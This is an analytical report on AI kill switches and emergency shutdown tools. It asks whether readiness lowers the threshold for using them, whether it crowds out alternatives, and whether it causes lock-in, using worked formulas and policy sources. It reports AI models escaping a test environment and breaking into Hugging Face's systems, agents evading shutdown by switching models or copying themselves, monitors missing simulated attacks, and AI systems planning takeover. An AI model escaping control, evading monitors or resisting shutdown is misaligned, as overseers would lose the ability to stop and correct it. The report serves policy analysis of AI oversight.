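# Does preparing emergency shutdown tools for AI make their use more likely?

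## What are emergency suppression tools for AI, and which exist?

An emergency suppression tool for AI is any prepared means of stopping, slowing or restricting an AI system, or AI development as a whole, in an emergency. Journalists and legislators usually call it a "kill switch", a term familiar from factories, where workers can cut off a machine after an accident. AI has no single switch. Companies run their systems in data centres around the world, with backup systems that save the work if one site fails (The Indian Express, 2026). The term therefore covers many measures, from stopping one customer to stopping an entire industry.

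Interest in these measures rose sharply in the summer of 2026. According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that experimental models had left their test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers host and share AI models, and within days two members of Congress had introduced a kill switch bill. In September Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered a panel of experts to study the idea, although he had vetoed a bill requiring kill switches nearly two years earlier. He published the panel's recommendations in November. The British government, by contrast, rejected a kill switch amendment to its cyber security bill. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, it argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not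 stop people elsewhere from building or misusing them.

Most of this debate is about whether the tools would work. A separate question is whether the people who hold them will shut AI down more readily once doing so takes a single order instead of weeks of improvisation, and whether that would be bad.

### From one account to the whole field

Account suspension is one of the narrowest tools. The company that runs the AI system refuses further requests from one user, while everyone else can keep using it. Businesses can already buy tools that work on this scale. Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells an "Agent Kill Switch" for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as running code or moving files. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, one agent or, in an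 emergency, an entire company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work.

Throttling slows a system down by giving it less computing power or letting it answer fewer requests per minute. Disabling a capability removes one function, such as running code, and leaves the rest. Withdrawing a model makes it unavailable to all users at once. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts that Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreign nationals and it could not tell them apart from American users.

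Developers can take all of these steps themselves because nearly all of today's AI runs in data centres, and customers reach it over a connection that the developer can close. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that shutdown is much harder once a copy runs on a customer's own machine. The shutdown command then needs a way into that machine, and the owner may tamper with the device to block it.

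Cutting power to a data centre is a blunter measure, since it stops everything in the building, including work unrelated to the emergency. The site's operator can do it, and in principle so can the electricity supplier. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that shutting down one building "could be trivially easy".

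The broadest measure is a halt, which means stopping work on the most capable AI systems (frontier AI development). In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) propose that governments prepare the capacity for a worldwide halt, mainly by controlling advanced chips. In this report, an "off switch" is the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop AI development or operation on demand, which a government could have for decades without ever calling a halt.

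Ranking suppression tools from narrow to broad hides the fact that the same kind of tool can be either. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), instead sorts the measures by "intervention level", roughly the part of the technical system on which somebody acts. The levels run from hardware and physical infrastructure to the software and communications networks through which an AI system does things in the world. Each level offers both narrow and drastic actions. On the network, someone can block a single internet address or break the connections between a great many. In a data centre, someone can disconnect one chip or the whole site. In software, a developer can restrict access to the interface through which other programs reach its model, for one customer or for all.

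Each level also has one or more "intervention owners", the people or firms with technical control of the shutdown mechanism and the ability to carry out an order. The owner need not be the company that made the AI. If a developer rents machines in another company's data centre, the data centre's owner controls the power supply. A telecommunications company may control the route by which an agent reaches its target.

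Ownership matters because an order has no effect until it reaches someone who can carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues list what an official would need to know before giving one: where the incident originates, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. A criminal who misuses a commercial model is easier to stop, because the developer can restrict his access or a network operator can block his address. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broad measures at once, with their owners acting together.

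### Building, authorising, using and continuing

People arguing about kill switches tend to conflate four decisions. Building a tool means creating and testing the technology. Authorising it means deciding who may use it and which events or findings, called triggers, permit or require its use. Using it means giving the order and carrying it out. Keeping it in use means leaving the restriction in place until somebody lifts it.

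A person can consistently support building shutdown tools and oppose giving the government power to order their use. Reason's article accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, tells the magazine that a federal power to order shutdowns is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He objects to the government's authority, not to the tools themselves. California's panel made separate recommendations on the two, though headlines treated them as one. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and state officials would gain the power to order a shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The US House of Representatives'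 *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also contains both a duty to build shutdown tools and a power to order their use, but sets no date on which an order would lapse.

From here on, a tool counts as ready if someone has built it, tested it and authorised its use, so that it can work at short notice. Many supposed AI kill switches don't meet that standard, and cutting the electricity is the clearest example. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully and swiftly cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. The means of cutting the power exist, but officials lack the legal authority and a procedure for doing it. The paper also criticises current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and paying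 too little attention to how anyone would stop it.

The June order to Anthropic shows that officials can restrict an AI model without a tool prepared for that purpose. The Commerce Department relied on export control law, which had never before been used to restrict an AI model already in operation. Any claim that preparing emergency tools makes their use more likely therefore needs a comparison with what officials would have done with the powers they already had.

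### Justified use and false alarms

A false alarm is a case in which someone uses the tool although the feared harm would not have occurred. A false alarm can still be justified, because justification depends on what the decision-maker could reasonably know at the time and on the downsides of acting and of waiting. For example, a pilot who abandons a take-off because of a warning light has acted well even if mechanics later find that a loose wire triggered it. A use can also be unjustified even though it prevents harm, as when an official shuts down a model to punish its maker and the model happened to be about to cause a disaster.

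A rise in false alarms does not by itself prove overuse. A successful AI shutdown also destroys much of the evidence about whether it was necessary, because nobody can see what the system would have done next.

At OpenAI, Axios reports, staff who receive an alert about a dangerous agent must pause its activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule accepts some unnecessary pauses to reduce the risk of leaving a dangerous agent running. Monitoring can also miss dangerous behaviour altogether. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials for each. The monitoring never caught half of the attacks and reliably caught only eight. Anthropic designed these attacks specially for the test, so the results don't give a detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour, but they do suggest that a shutdown tool may go unused during an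 emergency because no one has noticed the emergency.

Shutting down an AI model on a false alarm also does harm, because many businesses now build their daily work around a model owned by someone else. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a switch could cause economic harm if officials trigger it "too aggressively or without clear standards". The harm will grow as hospitals, banks and power grids come to depend more on AI.

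The threshold for use is the lowest probability of real danger at which a decision-maker would use the tool despite these drawbacks. For example, someone who keeps a folding umbrella by the front door may take it when the forecast gives a 20 per cent chance of rain. If the only umbrella is in the attic, the same person may not bother below 60 per cent. The threshold is higher because the umbrella is harder to get, even though the weather and the person's dislike of getting wet are the same.

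### What exists in late 2026

Companies have working versions of the narrower tools. A developer can suspend accounts, throttle a model it hosts or withdraw the model, and OpenAI says it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In the United States, government powers designed for AI emergencies are still proposals. California's legislature has not yet acted on the panel's recommendations, and the House bill has stalled. In September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a similar measure, the AI Emergency Button Act.

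Chips that run only with a valid licence are also a proposal, put forward in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It says that versions of the technology exist but need to be made harder to bypass. Barnett and colleagues were more pessimistic in July 2025, giving controls built into chips their lowest rating for technological readiness, which they reserve for techniques without functional prototypes. However, they saw no technical hurdle to restrictions that operators apply at the data centre itself.

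Some tools may not work. Legal questions aside, cutting grid power may fail because on-site backup supplies kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to use this measure against a moderately dangerous system on hardware they can identify, but even then they call it "at best a weak backstop". Barnett and colleagues doubt that anyone could shut down a system that has copied itself widely onto personal computers. The options they list for further research include blacking out parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic weapons.

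Withdrawing a model, which looks like the most dependable measure, may not stop an agent that uses it. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, writes in the Arizona Daily Star that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", a small program that gives the model its memory and instructions. If one company shuts its model off, the harness can send the same requests to a competitor's. Nguyen estimates that a harness takes 20 to 30 lines of code, which can sit anywhere on the internet, and concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop such an agent. A tool can be worth having without that certainty, but his argument implies that the measures closest to readiness are also the easiest for a determined agent to evade, which gives officials a reason to ask for broader ones.

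### Three questions in one

Three more terms describe what preparation might do over time. Path dependence means that earlier choices change how difficult or appealing later ones are. Someone who learned the piano as a child, for example, will find the organ easier to take up than the violin. Lock-in is path dependence so strong that a choice persists even when people know of a better one. An office with twenty years of records in an obsolete program may keep using it, though all the staff would prefer another, because converting the files would be too much work. Crowding out happens when preparing one response reduces effort or support for others, as when a family buys a fire extinguisher and then puts off repairing the faulty wiring. Thierer fears something similar for AI, a "false baseline of safety" at which companies meet the government's requirements and do no more.

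Whether preparation leads to use is really three questions. Do officials and companies use a tool more often once it is ready, because their threshold for use has fallen? Do they neglect the alternatives while they prepare it? And once they have used it, do they find it hard to stop? The answers may differ. A shutdown system might go unused for twenty years and still have taken money and attention from safety research, while an operator might use another system every week and lift the restriction within the hour. No study appears to have measured any of these effects for AI directly, so most of the evidence must come from analogies with other fields and from a handful of events in 2026.

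## How does readiness change the decision to act?

An official who receives an alarm about an AI system has to weigh the harm a shutdown might prevent against the damage the shutdown itself would do. A tested tool usually prevents more harm and causes less disruption than an improvised one. A sensible official will therefore act on weaker evidence once the tool is ready, even without becoming more nervous or reckless.

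### When acting pays

Weather forecasters use a simple version of this calculation, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to the early twentieth century. Palmer and Richardson explain in *Decisions, decisions…!* that when a precaution costs a tenth of the loss, people should take it whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. If a council can grit a road for £1,000 and expects £10,000 of accidents if ice forms on the untreated surface, it should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 10 per cent, and it will often grit on nights when no ice forms.

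Doctors reason in much the same way. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits Pauker and Kassirer with bringing the idea into medicine in 1975. Their "treatment threshold" is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor should treat a patient once there are no more tests to run.

A formula for AI needs one more term, because a shutdown may only partly work. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss if nobody acts, e the share of that loss that the tool would prevent, and C the cost of using the tool, including the disruption to people who depend on the system. Acting saves p × e × L on average, so it pays when

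p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the threshold for use:

p* = C / (e × L)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI incident would do 1,000 units of damage if nobody intervened. Without preparation, officials would have to work out during the incident whom to call and what else the shutdown would disable. The shutdown would itself do 50 units of damage and prevent only a fifth of the incident's damage, so officials would act only if the chance of real danger were at least 50 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 25%. With preparation, the shutdown would do 20 units of damage and prevent four-fifths of the incident's damage, which would lower the threshold to 20 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 2.5%.

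One way to lower C is to have a backup system ready to take over the work. *Safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI*, a blog post, proposes that regulators require AI companies to build and test such backups, usually weaker models that people trust more. In its main example, OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of one model are colluding in a cyberattack and immediately switches customers' security monitoring to the previous model. The author expects backups to make developers more willing to use remote shutdown powers over each other's systems, but doesn't know whether that would be desirable.

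Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes a similar argument about governments, without those doubts. He writes that leaders who know an emergency shutdown of infrastructure will do manageable harm are "more likely to authorize" it, and he counts this among the benefits of securing food and medical supplies in advance. Both works base their arguments on how decisions should go, and neither has data on how often anyone acted.

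The effect on the number of shutdowns depends on how many alarms lie between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose officials receive 26 alarms a year, most of them very weak. The table gives the average net benefit of using the tool on a single alarm of each kind (p × e × L − C).

| Alarms per year | Probability of real danger | Net benefit per use, unprepared | Net benefit per use, prepared |
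|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | −48 | −12 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −40 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 10 | 220 |

Preparation increases the number of alarms that justify a shutdown from one, the most serious, to six. The expected number of shutdowns caused by false alarms rises from 0.7 to 5.45 a year, so about nine in ten shutdowns are unnecessary. Officials are still right to act on all six alarms, because the expected net benefit rises from 10 to 320.

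About two-thirds of that gain, 210, comes from handling the one serious alarm with a better tool. The other 100 comes from the five extra shutdowns that the lower threshold allows. A government that distrusted its officials could forbid any use below the old threshold of 0.25 and still receive 220 of the 320. Officials act on the alarms at 0.05 only because preparation made the shutdown both cheaper and more effective. Lower cost alone would have reduced the threshold to 0.1, and greater effectiveness alone to 0.0625. These figures leave out the cost of building the tool, which in this example is worth paying up to 310 a year.

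### How low should the threshold be?

Medicine has a treatment threshold almost as low as one in forty. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, discuss patients who may have tuberculosis. The benefit of the drugs is about 36 times their harm, which puts the threshold at about 2.7 per cent. A doctor who follows the formula will therefore treat many people who don't have the disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that this "can hardly be considered a rational course of action", partly because it wastes resources. But a doctor can include wasted resources in C, which raises the threshold, so much of their objection is about what belongs in the formula.

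They also report that the tuberculosis threshold rose to between 20 and 60 per cent once researchers accounted for the decision-maker's regret. If regret affects officials' decisions about shutdowns in the same way, a tool could become far cheaper and more effective and still go unused at probabilities above the formula's threshold.

Fear of catastrophe is a reason to accept more false alarms. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, distinguishes between keeping the average loss low and avoiding a very large total loss. In his example, a hazard strikes on one day in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the damage. The average loss is lowest when forecasters wrongly warn on 8 per cent of the safe days, but someone who mainly wants to avoid a ruinous total does best at 23 per cent. An official who fears an irrecoverable AI disaster can therefore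 reasonably tolerate more needless shutdowns than one who only wants to keep the average loss low.

However, Stephenson found that forecasts of the most extreme events tend to be poor, and that a warning system for such events beats doing nothing, on average, only if it issues warnings much less often than the events occur. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when real events are rare. Suppose that a monitor catches nine out of ten real escapes by an AI system and also raises an alert on one safe day in a hundred. If real escapes happen on one day in 10,000, the probability that an alert is genuine is below 1 per cent. An official who mistook the monitor's 90 per cent detection rate for the probability that an alert is genuine would order many unnecessary shutdowns.

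False alarms also make people less willing to obey the next order. Roulston and Smith (2004) adapted the forecasters' calculation to allow for this and found that the best threshold can then be higher than the ordinary one. AI shutdowns are vulnerable to the same problem because officials depend on the equipment's owners to carry out their orders. In the worked example, the five extra shutdowns produce an average of 4.75 false alarms and a net benefit of 100. If each false alarm did more than about 21 units of damage to later cooperation, the extra shutdowns would do more harm than good.

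Gruetzemacher proposes a rule of thumb that doesn't use probabilities, in which officials reserve each class of containment for incidents that do roughly as much damage as the containment would. This matches the formula when the danger is certain and the tool works perfectly (p = 1 and e = 1), because acting is then worthwhile once L exceeds C. If the danger is only probable, L has to be much larger. He partly accounts for this by asking for extremely confident verification before anyone shuts down power or other critical infrastructure.

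### When more use becomes excessive use

Use is excessive when officials act at a lower probability than they would if they counted the costs to everyone. The most likely reason is that others bear some of those costs. Suppose each shutdown in the prepared example costs 60 in total, of which 20 falls on the agency and 40 on the hospitals, shops and banks that lose their AI systems for the day. The threshold should then be 60 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 0.075, but an agency that counts only its own 20 will still act at 0.025.

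Acting on the single serious alarm still yields a net benefit of 180. Each of the five shutdowns at 0.05 prevents an average of 40 units of damage but costs 60, so together they lose 100 and reduce the year's net benefit to 80. The agency has used the tool as often as in the first example and had the same number of false alarms, so an investigator could not tell the two cases apart by counting either. The investigator would need to know who bore the costs and whether the agency had considered them.

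Preparing a shutdown tool can be worthwhile even if the tool is then overused. If the uncounted 40 also applied before preparation, the old improvised shutdown caused 90 units of loss and prevented only 60 on average, for a net loss of 30 a year. The prepared tool does better than that, even with overuse. But the improvised version would be better for everyone if weak alarms were more common. With fifteen alarms a year at 0.05 instead of five, the agency would lose 300 on them and end the year with a net loss of 120, compared with 30 for the improvised version.

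A low threshold also makes errors of judgement more harmful. Suppose nervous officials judge every probability to be three times its true value. Before preparation this changes nothing, because an alarm at 0.05 looks like 0.15, which is still below the threshold of 0.25. After preparation the twenty weakest alarms look like 0.03 and cross the new threshold. In the original example, where shutdowns harm nobody else, those twenty shutdowns lose 240 a year, three-quarters of the benefit. Officials who are bad at estimating danger therefore do more damage with a ready tool than without one, unless somebody checks their estimates.

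Companies may make the opposite mistake. According to the post on safe fallbacks, a developer keeps much of the profit from running an AI system, while the rest of society would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. A developer that bears the full loss of 20 from a shutdown but counts only 200 of the 1,000 units of damage has a threshold of 0.125. It will ignore the five alarms at 0.05, although acting on them would have gained 100. A government may thus overuse the tool and the company that built it may underuse it, so it matters a great deal who holds it.

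### Pressures towards use

The formula assumes that people weigh benefits against drawbacks. People also worry about their budgets, reputations and consciences, and some of these worries begin only once the tool exists.

An agency that has paid for a shutdown system might use it to justify the spending and avoid looking wasteful. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three experiments on this tendency with 659 participants. In one, participants imagined that they had spent $80,000 developing a tent fabric when a rival brought out a better and cheaper tent. They were slightly more inclined to finish the project if the alternative was to sell the fabric for scrap than if they could sell it at the same price to a roofer who would use it. The effect did not appear in the scenario closest to an idle shutdown tool, which involved outdated tax software. But that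 scenario was a weak test because it did not change participants' sense of waste as intended.

A field experiment gives the idea even less support. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold a water purification product door to door in Zambia. Their paper, *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, found no consistent evidence that paying more made people use the product more. However, households willing to pay higher prices were more likely to use it anyway. Similarly, a government that spends heavily on shutdown tools may already have intended to use them, so a link between spending and use wouldn't show that the spending caused the use.

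The evidence on blame is better, although most of it comes from radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people, which suggested that the public blames radiologists more for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." An official who overrules an AI monitor would be in a similar position. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI makes mistakes. Publishing a monitor's error rate might therefore make it easier for officials to decline a shutdown.

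Those studies are about ignoring a warning. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) come closer to the case of ignoring a recommended measure. They described a cancer patient who got worse after chemotherapy and varied whether the doctor had followed an AI system's advice on the dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, American laypeople rated the reasonableness of the doctor's decision at an average of 5.45 out of 7 if the doctor had followed the advice and 4.74 if not. When it recommended an unusual dose, the scores were 5.16 and 5.03, too close to distinguish. German doctors and German laypeople showed the same pattern.

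If people judge officials as they judge doctors, the blame for inaction depends on whether a shutdown is the normal thing to do. Preparation could make it normal, because once a regulator has written and rehearsed a procedure, an official who declines to follow it departs from standard practice. Applying the findings about doctors to shutdowns is conjecture, however. It is also well established that people judge harm caused by acting more severely than the same harm caused by a failure to act, which could discourage officials from ordering a shutdown. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame* explains this difference mainly by who appears to have caused the harm. If a patient dies because an official switched off a hospital's AI system, the official appears to be the cause, but if the official waits and the system does the damage, the AI or its maker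 does.

Regret can also move the threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues explain that it falls when people would regret failing to help more than causing needless harm, and rises when the reverse is true. They cite a study in which doctors who had lost a patient while monitoring a small swelling in the aorta operated sooner on later patients, even where the guidelines advised against it. An official who acted too slowly in one AI incident may likewise act too quickly in the next. This makes the effect of readiness harder to identify, because governments often start preparing after a scare, as American legislators did after the Hugging Face break-in, and the scare itself may be the reason if shutdowns then become more common.

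Drills may encourage people to use a shutdown tool by making it familiar. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that doctors typically recommend treatments they know, and that members of World Health Organization (WHO) guideline panels sometimes feel attached to long-established practices and uncomfortable giving them less than a strong recommendation. Neither observation tests whether rehearsing an emergency measure makes people quicker to order it, so the claim about AI drills remains a plausible guess.

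An organisation that exists to operate the tool might also be too ready to use it. The staff of a shutdown agency would know more about shutdowns than about software patches, and they would find it hard to defend their budget after a long quiet period. The WHO panels again offer some indirect support. About 55 per cent of their strong recommendations relied on evidence that the panels had rated low or very low. Members explained that they wanted to avoid underuse of treatments they believed in and feared policymakers would ignore weaker wording. But panels only give advice, while an agency would have to answer for shutting down half the country's payment systems unnecessarily, which might make it more cautious. The claim that such an agency would overuse its tool is therefore mostly conjecture.

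Automatic triggers require people to make the decision in advance. Gruetzemacher recommends them for accidental loss of control, such as when AI systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene, and compares them to the mechanisms that halt stock trading or shut down a nuclear reactor. How often they operate depends on where engineers set the threshold. In the worked example, a trigger at 0.25 produces one shutdown a year and a trigger at 0.025 produces six, regardless of how officials feel at the time. But automation also removes the last chance for someone to notice that the alarm came from a scheduled test. Gruetzemacher also wants the mechanism to disconnect systems if an attacker tampers with it, which is sensible but will cause some needless shutdowns. Because of false alarms, he would generally keep automatic triggers away from the most destructive measures, except perhaps where people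 had lost the ability to act. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspect agents is a compromise that makes stopping the default but leaves time for somebody to object.

### How readiness could reduce use

Drills can also make officials less willing to order a shutdown. Officials who put the harm from a shutdown at 20 may learn in a rehearsal that an ambulance service depends on the model and that the real figure is 60. Their threshold then rises from 0.025 to 0.075, and in the worked example they go back from six shutdowns a year to one. A drill might also show that the tool prevents only a fifth of the damage instead of four-fifths, which would raise the original threshold from 0.025 to 0.1. A realistic test would expose problems like the one Colgan and colleagues warn about with backup power at data centres. It is unknown whether drills discourage officials more than they reassure them, and much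 depends on whether the organisers include the hospitals and businesses that a shutdown would harm.

A fast tool also lets officials wait before deciding. Suppose an AI system will do serious damage in three days, and an improvised shutdown takes two. Officials must give the order on the first day, when they know very little. If a prepared shutdown takes an hour, they can spend most of the three days investigating and decide against a shutdown if the danger turns out not to be real. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats each alarm as a single choice between acting now and never acting. Waiting makes sense only if the system can't use the time to hide or copy itself.

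Earlier detection makes a smaller response possible. Gruetzemacher describes a brief period after an AI system escapes when it is capable but still depends on computers that its pursuers can identify. They may need to isolate only one system or data centre if they catch it then, but may have to cut networks across a country once it has spread. Good monitoring could therefore increase the total number of interventions while making the most destructive ones rarer. Any test of whether preparation has led to overuse needs to count suspended accounts separately from national shutdowns. This argument is based on how the tools work, and it assumes that monitoring is good enough to catch systems early. Anthropic's monitoring missed many of the simulated attacks in its own test.

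Finally, shutdown tools might act as a deterrent. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI system planning to take control would face more uncertainty if it knew that people could contain it and were willing to bear the damage. The threat has to be credible, so on his account a lower threshold for shutdown could reduce the number of occasions that call for one. He acknowledges that a system which expects its developers to replace it soon might take greater risks, and a visible shutdown system could provoke the same reaction. People may be easier to deter. A company that knows a regulator can switch off its model within the hour has a reason to test it more carefully before release. But deterrence would have to be strong to prevent an increase in shutdowns. In the worked example, halving every kind of alarm would still leave an average of three shutdowns a year, compared with one before preparation.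 Getting back to one would require preventing five alarms in every six. All of this is conjecture, since Gruetzemacher offers no evidence that shutdown tools have deterred an AI system or its developer.

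## Does preparing a shutdown crowd out other responses?

A shutdown is only one way to deal with a dangerous AI system, and most of the others act earlier or do less damage. Alignment researchers try to make a system pursue the goals its developers intended. In a staged release, a developer offers a new model to a few users first and widens access once it knows how the model behaves. Targeted containment isolates a single system or data centre and leaves everything else running. Backup systems keep work going during a shutdown. Companies or governments can also slow development, which gives researchers more time to find faults before the next model arrives.

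Preparing a shutdown could weaken these alternatives by drawing money and attention away from them, by making people feel safe enough to take bigger risks, or by giving officials so much practice with one tool that they never learn to use the others.

Shutdown preparation may itself be neglected at present. Gruetzemacher says that work on AI safety has focused almost entirely on alignment and prevention, and that very little of it covers what to do after a system has escaped. If he is right, moving some effort towards shutdowns could be an improvement, because crowding out does harm only if the lost effort was worth more than the effort that replaced it.

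### Money and attention

Building a shutdown system takes resources from other safety work if the safety budget is fixed. If a company with 100 safety engineers assigns ten of them to the system and hires nobody, its other safety work loses a tenth of its staff. If a new law requires the system and the company hires ten more engineers to build it, the other work loses no staff.

Political attention is harder to expand. A legislative committee may have time for only one AI bill in a session, and work on kill switches leaves less time for rules on testing models before release. Shutdown tools may also get priority because they offend fewer people. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing society for AI emergencies partly because he thinks it is politically easier than slowing development and more certain to work than alignment research. He may well be right about the politics, but a government that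 doesn't want to slow development could use the same argument to avoid considering whether it should.

Preparing for a shutdown can also help the alternatives. A shutdown does less harm if a backup is ready, so a regulator that prepares for shutdowns has a reason to demand backups. Feldgoise and colleagues' list of what officials must know before giving an order is as useful for isolating one machine as for closing a data centre. Gruetzemacher's own plan for a hostile AI system starts with closer monitoring and targeted isolation, and includes power cuts only at its highest level. An agency that followed it would have more options than one that had thought only about prevention.

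### Why the practised tool keeps winning

People get better at what they practise, which gives them a reason to keep choosing it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this process for technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. For example, a track gauge is more valuable to a railway company when more of the connecting railways use it, according to the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*.

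In Arthur's model, chance events give one technology an early lead. The lead makes that technology better, which attracts more adopters and makes it better still. The market can end up with an inferior technology, and ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it. Expectations can strengthen the effect, since people who expect everyone else to choose a technology have another reason to choose it. In an earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur points out that the result can be inefficient even when every choice is rational.

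Emergency drills could work in the same way. Suppose a planner scores each tool on how well it would work in an emergency. A shutdown starts at 6 and gains 1 point with each shutdown drill, while targeted containment starts at 5 and gains 2 points with each containment drill. The planner always drills the tool with the higher current score, which seems sensible because they would use that tool if an emergency happened tomorrow.

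| Number of drills | Shutdown, if drilled every time | Containment, if never drilled | Containment, if drilled every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 11 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 16 | 5 | 25 |

The planner drills the shutdown first because it scores 6 and containment scores 5. That drill raises the shutdown's score to 7, so the planner drills it again and never practises containment. With equal practice, containment would have matched the shutdown after one drill and scored higher from the second. After ten drills the shutdown scores 16, whereas containment would have scored 25 if the planner had drilled it instead.

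A small accident could have reversed this. If the shutdown team had been ill on the first day and the planner had drilled containment instead, containment would have scored 7 and shutdown 6. The same rule would have kept the planner drilling containment from then on. Changing course gets harder as the drills go on. At the start, a bonus of just over one point would persuade the planner to try containment. After ten shutdown drills, the bonus would have to exceed eleven points, and containment would need six drills to overtake shutdown.

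Some of what people learn in a shutdown drill, such as whom to telephone, would also help with containment. If each shutdown drill added half a point to containment, then after ten drills shutdown would score 16 and containment 10, and containment would need only four drills of its own to overtake. The planner would still never begin those drills, because shutdown would be ahead every time they compared the scores.

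The planner's mistake is to compare the tools as they are today and ignore how fast each one improves. A planner who knew these rates would choose containment at once, but officials can't know them until they have tried both tools. The simplest remedy is to drill every tool a few times before settling on one. The scores are invented, and a real agency would probably spread its practice more widely than this planner. But the example shows how preparation could lead to more shutdowns even if officials never became careless. In an emergency, a planner with a good shutdown tool and a poor containment tool might reasonably close a data centre to stop one misbehaving agent.

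### False reassurance

People who feel protected sometimes take more risks. Economists call this moral hazard, although they disagree about what the term covers. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024), a book about experiments on preventing disasters, uses a strict definition. Under it, buying health insurance and taking up skydiving counts as moral hazard only if the new risks exceed what the insurance covers.

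That definition is useful for AI because it allows for some extra risk. Suppose a developer's new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing 1,000 units of damage, for an expected loss of 10. A shutdown tool that prevents four-fifths of the damage reduces the expected loss to 2. If the tool reassures the developer into releasing a riskier model, with a 5 per cent chance of the same disaster, the expected loss returns to 10. The public is then as safe as it was without the tool, and may have gained a more useful model.

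The larger danger is that the developer overestimates the tool. If the shutdown prevents only a fifth of the damage, the expected loss with the riskier model is 40, four times the expected loss before anyone built the tool. Reassurance does most harm when people expect too much of a shutdown, which is an easy mistake when they have tried it only in drills.

### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take this worry much further in *AI Safety*. They ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk would be irresponsible, because she would break a few bones if she fell now but may die if she falls from higher up.

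They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to occur, where a failure means something like an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse things are expected to go.
3. AI is expected to be more powerful at its first failure if people provide safety measures than if they don't.
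4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle. They expect most readers to want to reject the conclusion, and ask them which premise is wrong. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't grow more dangerous over time.

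The argument can survive without certainty that AI will cause a disaster. Nobody can have that certainty, which is why the first premise looks like the weakest. Suppose AI without the safety measure would certainly fail early and do 10 units of damage, while AI with the measure would either never fail or fail later and do 100. The measure then reduces the expected damage only if its chance of preventing failure altogether is above 90 per cent. A critic therefore needs to do more than show that failure is very likely rather than certain.

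If damage grows more slowly, so that the later failure would do 15 units of damage instead of 100, the measure is worthwhile once it has more than a one-in-three chance of preventing it. The dispute is therefore about whether safety measures reduce the chance of failure by a larger factor than they increase the damage a failure would do. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to be pessimistic but no estimates.

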